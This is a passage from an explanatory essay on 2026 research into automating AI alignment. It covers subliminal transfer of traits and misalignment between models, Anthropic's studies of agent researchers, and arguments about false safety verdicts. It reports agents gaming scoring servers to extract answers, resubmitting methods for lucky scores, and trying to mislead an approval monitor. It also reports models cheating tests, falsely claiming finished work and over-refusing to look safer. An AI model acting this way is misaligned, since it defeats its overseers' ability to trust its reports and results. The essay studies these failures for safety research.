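*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers give a teacher model a prompt stating that it loves a particular animal, such as owls, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that isn't purely numbers in the right format, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. Then they ask this student for its favourite animal. A control student goes through the same training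 on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt.

Students often acquired the teacher's preference. In one case the teacher's prompt favoured Donald Trump, and the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the effect was inconsistent. Students of the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on data from teachers that preferred those animals. Sequences of chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

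*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a list of numbers can pass on a fondness for owls. The teacher's prompt shifts its internal activations in a particular direction. That shift makes the model talk about owls when asked about animals, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model produces. A student trained to reproduce those numbers can do so by acquiring the same shift, which also gives it the fondness for owls. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. The signal may be concentrated in a few places, since earlier work summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that it depends mostly on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens.

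Misalignment can pass from teacher to student by the same route as a harmless liking for owls. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers misaligned by training them on bad responses to a narrow set of requests, such as those for medical advice. The teachers then trained students on harmless prompts, and the students became misaligned too. The transfer was stronger when the students wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only supplied a probability for each token than when the students copied the teacher's writing. Training with an aligned teacher also restored a misaligned model's alignment.

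An AI judge can also pass on a trait when it gives only one score per answer. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored them. The students' preferences moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 set-ups. The models were small, and so were the shifts, which typically changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by a few per cent. A person reading the students' text would have found no mention of an animal.

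### Do teacher and student need the same starting weights?

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model, and they had a theoretical reason to expect this. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the proof shows that if the two models start with the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own training objective. The proof covers only one step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee the same result once the student's weights have changed.

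Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that taking the teacher from a different model family reduces the risk of subliminal learning but doesn't remove it, so shared weights are not strictly necessary. They trained students on number sequences and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. With Pythia, a family of small open models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, and the typical rise among those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Some transfer occurred even between different architectures.

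The advantage of using different models was less clear when the teacher supplied full probabilities for text the student had written. Same-model pairs then showed no consistent lead, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities cover every possible next word, including "bear", so the student can learn the preference even if the text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues hid the animal names in a related test, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

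Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a model's weights.

A chain of overseers is therefore riskiest when a model judges or writes training data for a copy of itself. This is convenient, and constitutional training has done it. A judge from another model family is safer in this respect. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from such judges, although they could have missed some because the effects are so small.

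### Ten generations

Vo and colleagues tested how far a trait passes along a chain of models. They trained a model to prefer owls, used number sequences it generated to train a fresh copy of the original model, used that copy's numbers to train another, and continued for ten generations. The original model never mentioned owls in its answers about animals. The first model in the chain mentioned them in every answer, the next in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%.

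The trait faded much more slowly than the pⁿ model predicts. Most of the loss came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers, and later generations lost less and less. If every generation had kept 55.6% of the previous one's preference, only about 0.3% would have been left by the tenth.

The researchers also measured how far each model's internal activations had moved toward those of the owl-loving teachers. By that measure, the tenth generation still had more than half of the original shift. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but the internal shift remained. Adding that shift to the untouched original model, also without the prompt, made it mention owls in 19% of its answers. A developer who tested the tenth generation only without the system prompt would have concluded that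 the trait was gone.

These conditions favoured the trait. Vo and colleagues picked two of the three starting models because many of their number sequences passed the filter. Another starting model had an equally strong preference for owls but produced so little usable data that its chain ended. Every generation also started from the same original weights. If the results on starting weights hold for larger models, a chain in which each system is built from a newly trained base should pass on less of the trait. Nobody has yet run the ten-generation test with a harmful trait, or with a trait that affects how a model judges its successor.

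## What have AI agents achieved as alignment researchers?

A long chain of overseers works best if each system finds better ways to align the next one. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested whether current agents can find such methods with little human direction. In April, Wen and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery.

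### Nine agents and a scoring server

The teacher in the April study was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Fine-tuning models this small takes less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better. The student trained on questions from two collections of human preferences and was tested on questions from those two and two others.

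The two researchers who set the human baseline spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. PGR is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes. The nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no correct labels in it, and they shared findings and code. They could test ideas as often as they liked by sending their students' predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. After five days, or 800 hours of work in total across the nine agents, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

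The forum post *takes on automating alignment* argues that people might have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but cheap experiments are a large part of what agents offer. Chen and colleagues later paid human researchers $150 an hour, and at that rate 800 hours of work would cost $120,000 in wages alone.

A better reason to discount the 0.97 is that the agents saw their test score after every submission. They were therefore picking the best of many attempts on the same questions used to measure their success. A method can score highest this way partly through luck.

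### A method that corrects the teacher

One of the agents' methods reached a PGR of 0.78 by estimating how much to trust the teacher on each question. It first asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders. From the answers, it estimates the probability that reply A is better and how stable the student's opinion is. It then estimates the teacher's error rates on different types of question, using features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the two models agree. Because there is no answer key, it picks the error rates that make the teacher's labels most likely, given the student's opinions.

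Bayes' rule then combines the two models' opinions. If the teacher has chosen A,

P(A is better) = t × s / (t × s + f × (1 − s))

where t is the chance that the teacher chooses A when A is better, and f is the chance that it chooses A when B is better. Suppose the student gives A only a 30% chance. On a type of question where the teacher is unreliable, with t at 0.7 and f at 0.4, the formula gives 43%, so the corrected label leans towards B. Where the teacher is reliable, with t at 0.95 and f at 0.05, the formula gives 89% and the teacher's choice stands.

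The student trains on the corrected labels, and its new predictions help correct the labels again. After two rounds, it answers the test questions without the teacher. The confidence loss from OpenAI's 2023 experiment also mixed the two models' predictions, but it gave the student's the same weight on every question.

Some of the other methods were stranger. One rated each weak label partly by whether similar examples had the same label, using the strong model's internal representations to measure similarity. It then trained the student on the higher-rated half and reached 0.75. The researchers could still follow all of these methods, and say that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if people keep rewarding agents for the score alone.

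### Do the methods work elsewhere?

The agents developed their methods on chat preferences only. The researchers then applied two of these methods to judging whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not the design. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and Anthropic says the code score is double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on the strong model's unaided judgment, which was much poorer for code.

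These results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents could not tune their methods to the new tasks. They suggest that agents can find useful methods, but that a method's score on one dataset is a poor guide to whether it will work on another.

The unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used the method that corrects the teacher's labels. The formula helps explain why it gained so little. Claude's preferences between the replies were weak, so s was close to 50%. With s at exactly 50%, even the unreliable teacher's choice of A comes out at 64%, so the teacher's label doesn't change. The researchers suspect that they drew out Claude's opinion badly, because they made it name a reply in a single token without reasoning first. They tried only one method, and it wasn't the agents' best, so it's still unclear whether such methods can help at production scale.

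### Ten failures and several tests for each

Chen and colleagues tested agents on ten alignment failures. For each failure, they chose three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve and kept another hidden, which made it harder to succeed on one dataset alone. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked together on each failure for up to 48 hours, using a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four other agents had already surveyed the published research for them.

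For each idea, an agent wrote a short paper explaining the method before it had any results that could bias the explanation. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark questions or that had a stronger model write the training answers. Most methods therefore trained the small model partly on its own outputs. Training took about 30 minutes on one chip, and then a separate program tested the model.

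The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for n benchmarks is

(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40%. If it closes none of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't make up for a poor result on a hard benchmark by doing even better on an easy one.

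A side experiment showed why this was worthwhile. The researchers scored one team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model did worse than before training.

### Tests that the agents never saw

The hidden benchmark measured the same failure in a different setting, and the agents' computer accounts had no permission to read it.

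| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | What the hidden benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | New questions, with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request disguised by an attack | An unfamiliar family of attacks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool outputs | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | Unfamiliar games |
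| Deception | Saying something it knows is false when under pressure | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | A different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the real goal | Choices in text adventures |
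| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks that the agents could work on. On the hidden benchmarks, the best method for each failure beat the untrained model. The methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though this is a modest test of scale because none of the original models had more than about 7 billion parameters.

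The researchers also ran Petri, the tool in which one model draws out bad behaviour from another, and the methods helped with almost every failure, though by widely varying amounts. Petri's judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. For prompt injection, the reported method lowered the average from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the average fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to a perfect score, although the best method in that run had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. On Petri, a method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well as the winner. The later stages of the search seem to have improved benchmark scores more than honesty.

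Anthropic says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the study's appendix shows that the trained models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases. For five failures, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The methods still passed because a model was rejected only if the loss was statistically clear. With so few test questions, that required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

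A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In another experiment, twelve agents worked for a week to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92. The submission with the highest overall score, 48.02, more than doubled the winner's 21.61, but the researchers' rules disqualified it for refusing too many harmless requests. Of the 73 submissions that failed the checks, 69 failed the one for such refusals. Without that check, the score would have rewarded the agents for making the model less useful.

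### 28 researchers with eight hours each

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had already written a paper on one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, which the agents overtook after an average of 6.4 hours.

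The people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents saw a score after every attempt, and the researchers reported the best of about 150 attempts. This difference is especially important because the score is a geometric mean, so an idea that improves two benchmarks and leaves a third unchanged scores zero. Someone who could see that result might fix the problem in an afternoon. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

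Anthropic compares the agents with people using the example of deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. But the 85% is the average of the agents' best results over several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six people's ideas. When Anthropic compares Claude's best method with the best human proposal, Claude leads by 20%.

The best human and agent ideas for reducing deception were also similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement in them was true, so the model had to respond to the statement's truth rather than simply learn to contradict people. This looks like the kind of refinement that comes from trying a method and seeing where it fails.

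Thirty runs in which agents started from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which agents chose their own direction. However, both groups of agents had read the same survey of human research, so the experiment shows only that one more human suggestion added little.

### Many agents with the same idea

Nine agents aren't much better than one if they all try the same thing, so Wen and colleagues gave each a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human score, but they progressed more slowly and finished well behind the directed agents. In preliminary tests, agents also did worse with too much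 direction, when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps.

Both studies measured this narrowing with Shannon entropy. The researchers sorted the methods into families and calculated

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of ideas that belong to family i. If the ideas are spread evenly over eight families, H is 3 bits, and if they all belong to one family, it is 0. Chen and colleagues ran several teams on jailbreaks, some of which started with five different human ideas, one for each agent. These teams began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams whose members shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the run all the teams were near 0.4 bits, which is what H would be if 92% of the ideas belonged to one family and the rest to another.

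In this study, though, the narrowing did little visible damage. Scores for sycophancy kept rising even though 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This result probably differs from the one for weak supervision because published research already contained a workable treatment for sycophancy, which the agents had read about. For weak supervision, the published methods that people had tuned reached only 0.23, so there was more to gain from trying other approaches.

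The researchers also tried forcing the agents to be original by approving only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. The winning method for power seeking then did much better in the Petri audits, but the one for sycophancy did worse. With or without this rule, a team of agents settling on one approach is weak evidence for it, because the agents are copies of the same model and read one another's results, which makes their agreement closer to one opinion than to five or nine separate ones.

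### How the agents exploited the scoring

In the April study, agents found several ways to raise their scores without learning anything about weak supervision. Some exploited patterns in the data. For example, one agent always picked the most common answer to a maths problem. In the coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those models was usually right. They also wrote tests and ran the programs, which is a sensible way to check code but defeats the purpose of an experiment about work that nobody can check directly.

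Other agents exploited the scoring server. An agent could change one prediction, resubmit the whole set and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer to that question. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. One agent trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the one that scored highest by chance, and used it to train the next generation.

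Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they closed off some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only with an extremely strict limit of around ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on less familiar questions didn't expose the shortcuts in maths and coding, because the same patterns held in those questions. The researchers therefore let the agents search only on chat preferences, and they recommend trying any successful method on an entirely new dataset.

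The August study blocked some of these ways of cheating by having agents submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they couldn't extract the answers one at a time. The researchers still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), which they excluded. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 runs reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

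The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the researchers caught. Another Claude model searched the transcripts for suspicious passages, and Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, made the final decision. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Agents may also be poor at detecting cheating. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduced HackBench, a benchmark of whether research agents can locate reward hacks, and found that current agents can't do it well enough.

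### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In nearly all these experiments, a powerful agent improved a much smaller model, but the chain requires a system to align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this once, giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align. That version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. The difference in capability was small, since Sonnet 5 scores 156 on an index of general capability and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

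Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It had to reduce the ten failures overall, as measured by Petri, without making any of them significantly worse. The rules also disqualified solutions that made the model refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets, and brought the early version to an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72%.

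This is an impressive result for so little data, and the closest either study comes to a real link in the chain. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but the comparison is unfair because production training has to prepare a model for far more than these ten failures. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the same Petri score that the researchers reported at the end, and its success on the smaller models shows that such a score can rise much more than other measures do. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo it.

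### Where the score comes from

In both studies, a machine could compute the score, but people had decided what it should measure. For each candidate benchmark in the August study, they read about 25 questions and 25 model responses to confirm that the answers were right and that the questions drew out the failure. They also chose the checks on capability and refusals. Human direction may still matter most in deciding what to measure. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, the task was to create benchmarks, and people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is consistent with the finding that human ideas gave Chen and colleagues' agents no advantage, because those agents started with the benchmarks already in place.

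In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe Google DeepMind agents that compare a model before and after a change and tell safety researchers how its behaviour differs. Several of the company's alignment projects have used these agents. *Gram* (2026), which builds on Petri, tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to sabotage their work. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of the simulations, and investigator agents then helped find out why.

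Shah and Farquhar are nevertheless unsure whether automated auditing matters for existential safety. They think a test that a deceptive model couldn't fool would be hugely important, but that building one looks intractable. The same doubt applies to the Petri scores in the August study, since a model trained to do well in audits may have learned only how to pass them.

Neither study tested agents on what Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, calls conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that automation is most dangerous for work that people can't reliably judge. Leike, who worked on the April study, accepts in *Alignment is not solved* that tasks such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing could become a bottleneck. He suggests letting models try many things,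 filtering the results, and repeating the most interesting ones many times. Repetition would catch lucky results like those of the agents that resubmitted the same method, but not a mistake in the measure itself, which would recur each time.

Some failures are also slow to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that harder problems may appear only when a model has been working for days, which would slow the search for fixes. Their five agents could make about 150 attempts in two days because each attempt needed only half an hour of training. If each needed a week of observation, the same number of attempts would take the five agents 30 weeks.

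## How could an honest AI workforce still reach a false verdict of safety?

The agents in the two Anthropic studies had a score to aim at. Each round of the chain ends with a judgment about whether the next system is safe enough to use, and nobody can score that judgment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, argues that this judgment could be badly wrong even if every agent is honest. Agents might also sabotage the research on purpose, but that is a separate way for the plan to fail. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about a developer who is confident but wrong that the next system is safe. They therefore also leave aside the case in which the research finds no solution, because the developer would then know not to go ahead.

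### What a safety assessment has to do

The chain can continue only if the safety assessment gives the next system a low chance of scheming. The assessment also has to be calibrated, which means that about one in a hundred of the systems given a 1% chance of scheming really is scheming. If the next system will also do alignment research, the assessment must cover whether people could judge that research well enough to assess the system after it.

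Researchers can measure a model's mathematical ability directly by giving it problems, but they can't measure its alignment this way. To see whether a very capable model would do serious harm if it had the chance, they would have to give it the chance. So they rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models they have trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to decide how much these results reveal about the system the developer wants to use.

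That decision has no clear standard. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if people can verify success and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People are very good at recognising buses in pictures, for example, even though hardly anyone could write down what makes a picture show a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and the history of science suggests that many research judgments are like this. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite the lack of evidence for it.

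A flawed judgment can spoil a single result. Suppose agents develop a training method, test it on a thousand questions, and report that the model lies half as often. The count is correct, but the questions all resemble exam questions, and the model lies mostly during long jobs when it has fallen behind. The agents are wrong to conclude that the method makes models honest, but a reviewer who also thinks of honesty as answering questions truthfully will approve the conclusion.

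An assessment can also reach the wrong conclusion even when all its results are correct, because it has to combine many pieces of evidence that often share the same uncertainties.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. Each paper gives some evidence that the next system isn't scheming. They don't quantify the example, but doing so is easy.

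Say that the staff start with even odds that the system is scheming. If the theory is right, each paper's good result is twice as likely to come from a system that isn't scheming as from one that is. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would produce the same good results as easily as an honest one. Let L be how likely a scheming system is to produce all the results in n papers, compared with a system that isn't scheming. Then

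L = 0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ + 0.1

and, from even odds, the chance that the system is scheming is L / (1 + L).

For one paper, L is 0.55 and the chance of scheming is 35.5%. Each of the ten papers could honestly report that figure, which already accounts for doubt about the theory. A developer who assumes the papers are independent will multiply their L values and get 0.55¹⁰, which treats the same doubt about the theory as ten unrelated doubts.

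| Papers | Chance of scheming, treating the papers as independent | Chance of scheming, allowing for the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

With ten papers, the developer believes that the risk is about 1 in 400 when it is really about 1 in 11, even though no paper contains an error. More papers of the same kind would make the developer more confident but barely change the real risk, which can't fall below 1 in 11 while the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. A single study that tested the theory itself and cut that chance to 1% would lower the real risk with ten papers to 1.1%.

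Real assessments are harder because the developer isn't given the 10% figure. Reviewers can easily see that two papers use the same technique, but they may not notice an assumption they all share. Comparing the papers in pairs can also miss connections, since a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. These connections can change suddenly. If a new system learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

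A developer could avoid some of this by asking an agent to pick the few papers that matter most. Fewer papers would be easier to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's opinion of which ones matter.

### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

People already make both kinds of error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation would make them harder to find, mainly because training on human approval rewards AIs for research that looks right. The mistakes that survive such training will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice.

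Reviewers may miss other mistakes because no person would have made them. An agent might save its test in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. A reviewer could learn to look for that, but models can also recognise an author from subtle clues in a text, so they could identify a test from ordinary wording that a reviewer would never think to check. Later, the best arguments for a method may use concepts that people can't follow.

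Agents produce far more research than people do, so reviewers would have to hurry. Copies of one model also have the same weights and training data, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes than human researchers, even though people share biases too.

Current models sometimes pass off bad work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. But impossible tasks are an extreme case, and this sort of lie is fairly easy to catch. There are no comparable figures for the subtle errors that the argument is about, or for how many would survive review in AI research compared with human research. The claim that automation makes the problem worse is therefore a plausible but untested prediction.

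The prediction is most convincing for a later stage, when agents choose what to measure. People invented the PGR score, and agents then tried to raise it. If an agent invents the next measure and that measure has a hidden flaw, every study that tries to improve scores on it will inherit the flaw.

### Can developers learn by trial and error?

Science usually survives bad judgment because later experiments expose it. This works well in physics, which eventually abandoned the aether, but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment can't rely on later correction because an overoptimistic assessment may lead a developer to release a misaligned system, which could cause catastrophic harm before anyone finds the error.

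This argument is too strong as a description of 2026. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. Developers can learn from a failure if they notice it and can repair the damage. Systems a few generations from now might be able to hide a failure or make it irreversible, so the argument applies much more strongly to later rounds of the chain than to the current one.

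### Would human researchers do any better?

Much of the argument also applies to human research. People aligning a superintelligence without AI help would still depend on proxies and have to combine related evidence. So the argument favors human research only if AI errors are much harder to catch than human errors, and no one has measured whether they are.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Developers can repeat this thousands of times with the same agent, which they could never do with human authors. However, the exercise only covers errors that somebody thought to plant.

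Carlsmith proposes addressing this by automating experiments before conceptual research, but Bowkis and colleagues see judgment calls even in the experimental stage. An agent that looks for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read the transcript. The success of Carlsmith's order depends on whether people can check these small decisions more reliably than the final judgment of safety. That seems likely for any single decision, but less likely for the combined effect of thousands.

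A more cautious reply is to automate only tasks that a machine can score. Chen and colleagues call their project comparatively safe because they judge methods by benchmarks fixed in advance, so no reviewer has to be persuaded. This protects the score from a reviewer's bad judgment, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from the score. Their method for reducing deception did much better on its benchmarks than in a separate audit, and they know this only because people had decided to run the audit. They would leave the choice of benchmarks to people, which keeps agents from making the hardest judgments but limits how much of the research agents can take over.

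Anthropic proposes retraining until several largely independent checks raise no warning. The ten papers are a more serious problem for this proposal, because a developer can't show that the checks are independent by counting them.

### Training agents to judge better

Rewarding agents for human approval won't teach them to make these judgments well. Bowkis and colleagues consider two other ways to teach this and find a gap in each.

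Developers could train agents on a related task that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they might want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They can't easily grade such designs, but they can train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that predicts them well may have learned a lot about what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict something other than honesty, and nobody can check for this without a way to grade the designs.

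Some people in the industry are more optimistic and expect training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to improve models' judgment generally. Models already write well, for example, even though no formula defines good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing and so could reward it directly. A better test would be a skill that models learned even though people couldn't judge it, but examples are hard to produce. A theory that predicted when skills carry over would remove the need for examples, but no such theory exists yet.

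The other approach is to improve the supervision with methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling, which break a hard question into easier ones. In a safety assessment, some of these smaller questions would still be hard. For example, one might be how relevant an experiment on a small model trained to misbehave is to a much larger model that wasn't. Experts would disagree about the answer, but most of these methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct one. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows whether this is true of alignment research.

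Putting the answers back together is harder still. Debate works most naturally on a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if each step is true. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, like the ten papers, and existing methods have no satisfactory rule for combining them. Engineers who write safety cases use Bayesian belief networks, a tool from statistics that diagrams how each uncertain claim affects the others. The calculation is correct if somebody has drawn the right connections, but the network can't account for an assumption that nobody has noticed.

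Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions with known answers. Agents could try to forecast sets of related events, which would show whether they count shared evidence only once. They could also continue real research projects whose results came out after their training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture most of what it found. Developers would score these studies by how well a different agent could predict the original conclusions from them. The studies would be few enough for people to read properly.

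### How real safety assessments hold up

Developers already publish assessments of this kind, although people still do most of the combining. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues for eight claims about misalignment. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning an ability to undermine the methods used to evaluate and monitor them. Several later claims depend on this one. They say a kind of misalignment is unlikely partly because Anthropic hasn't seen it in earlier models or in its tests, which is weak evidence if a model could hide it. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities first among the limitations. It also had Claude review the assessment, so an AI system already has a small part in judging whether its own family of models is safe.

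METR's verdict on these claims is mixed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. But they call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

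This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself, because a chain of AIs aligning AIs needs assessments that stay correct as the systems become more capable, and limited capability is the only reason for confidence that is certain to weaken.

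METR's other reviews found similar problems. In March, METR (2026) had already warned in its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage risk report that a model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic was less confident about its strongest internal model than in previous reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

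METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again accepts that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an assessment published the same day, METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. These researchers were experts with unusual access, and the systems they were studying weren't trying to do their research for them, so combining evidence will probably not be the easy part later.

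### When monitors can see less

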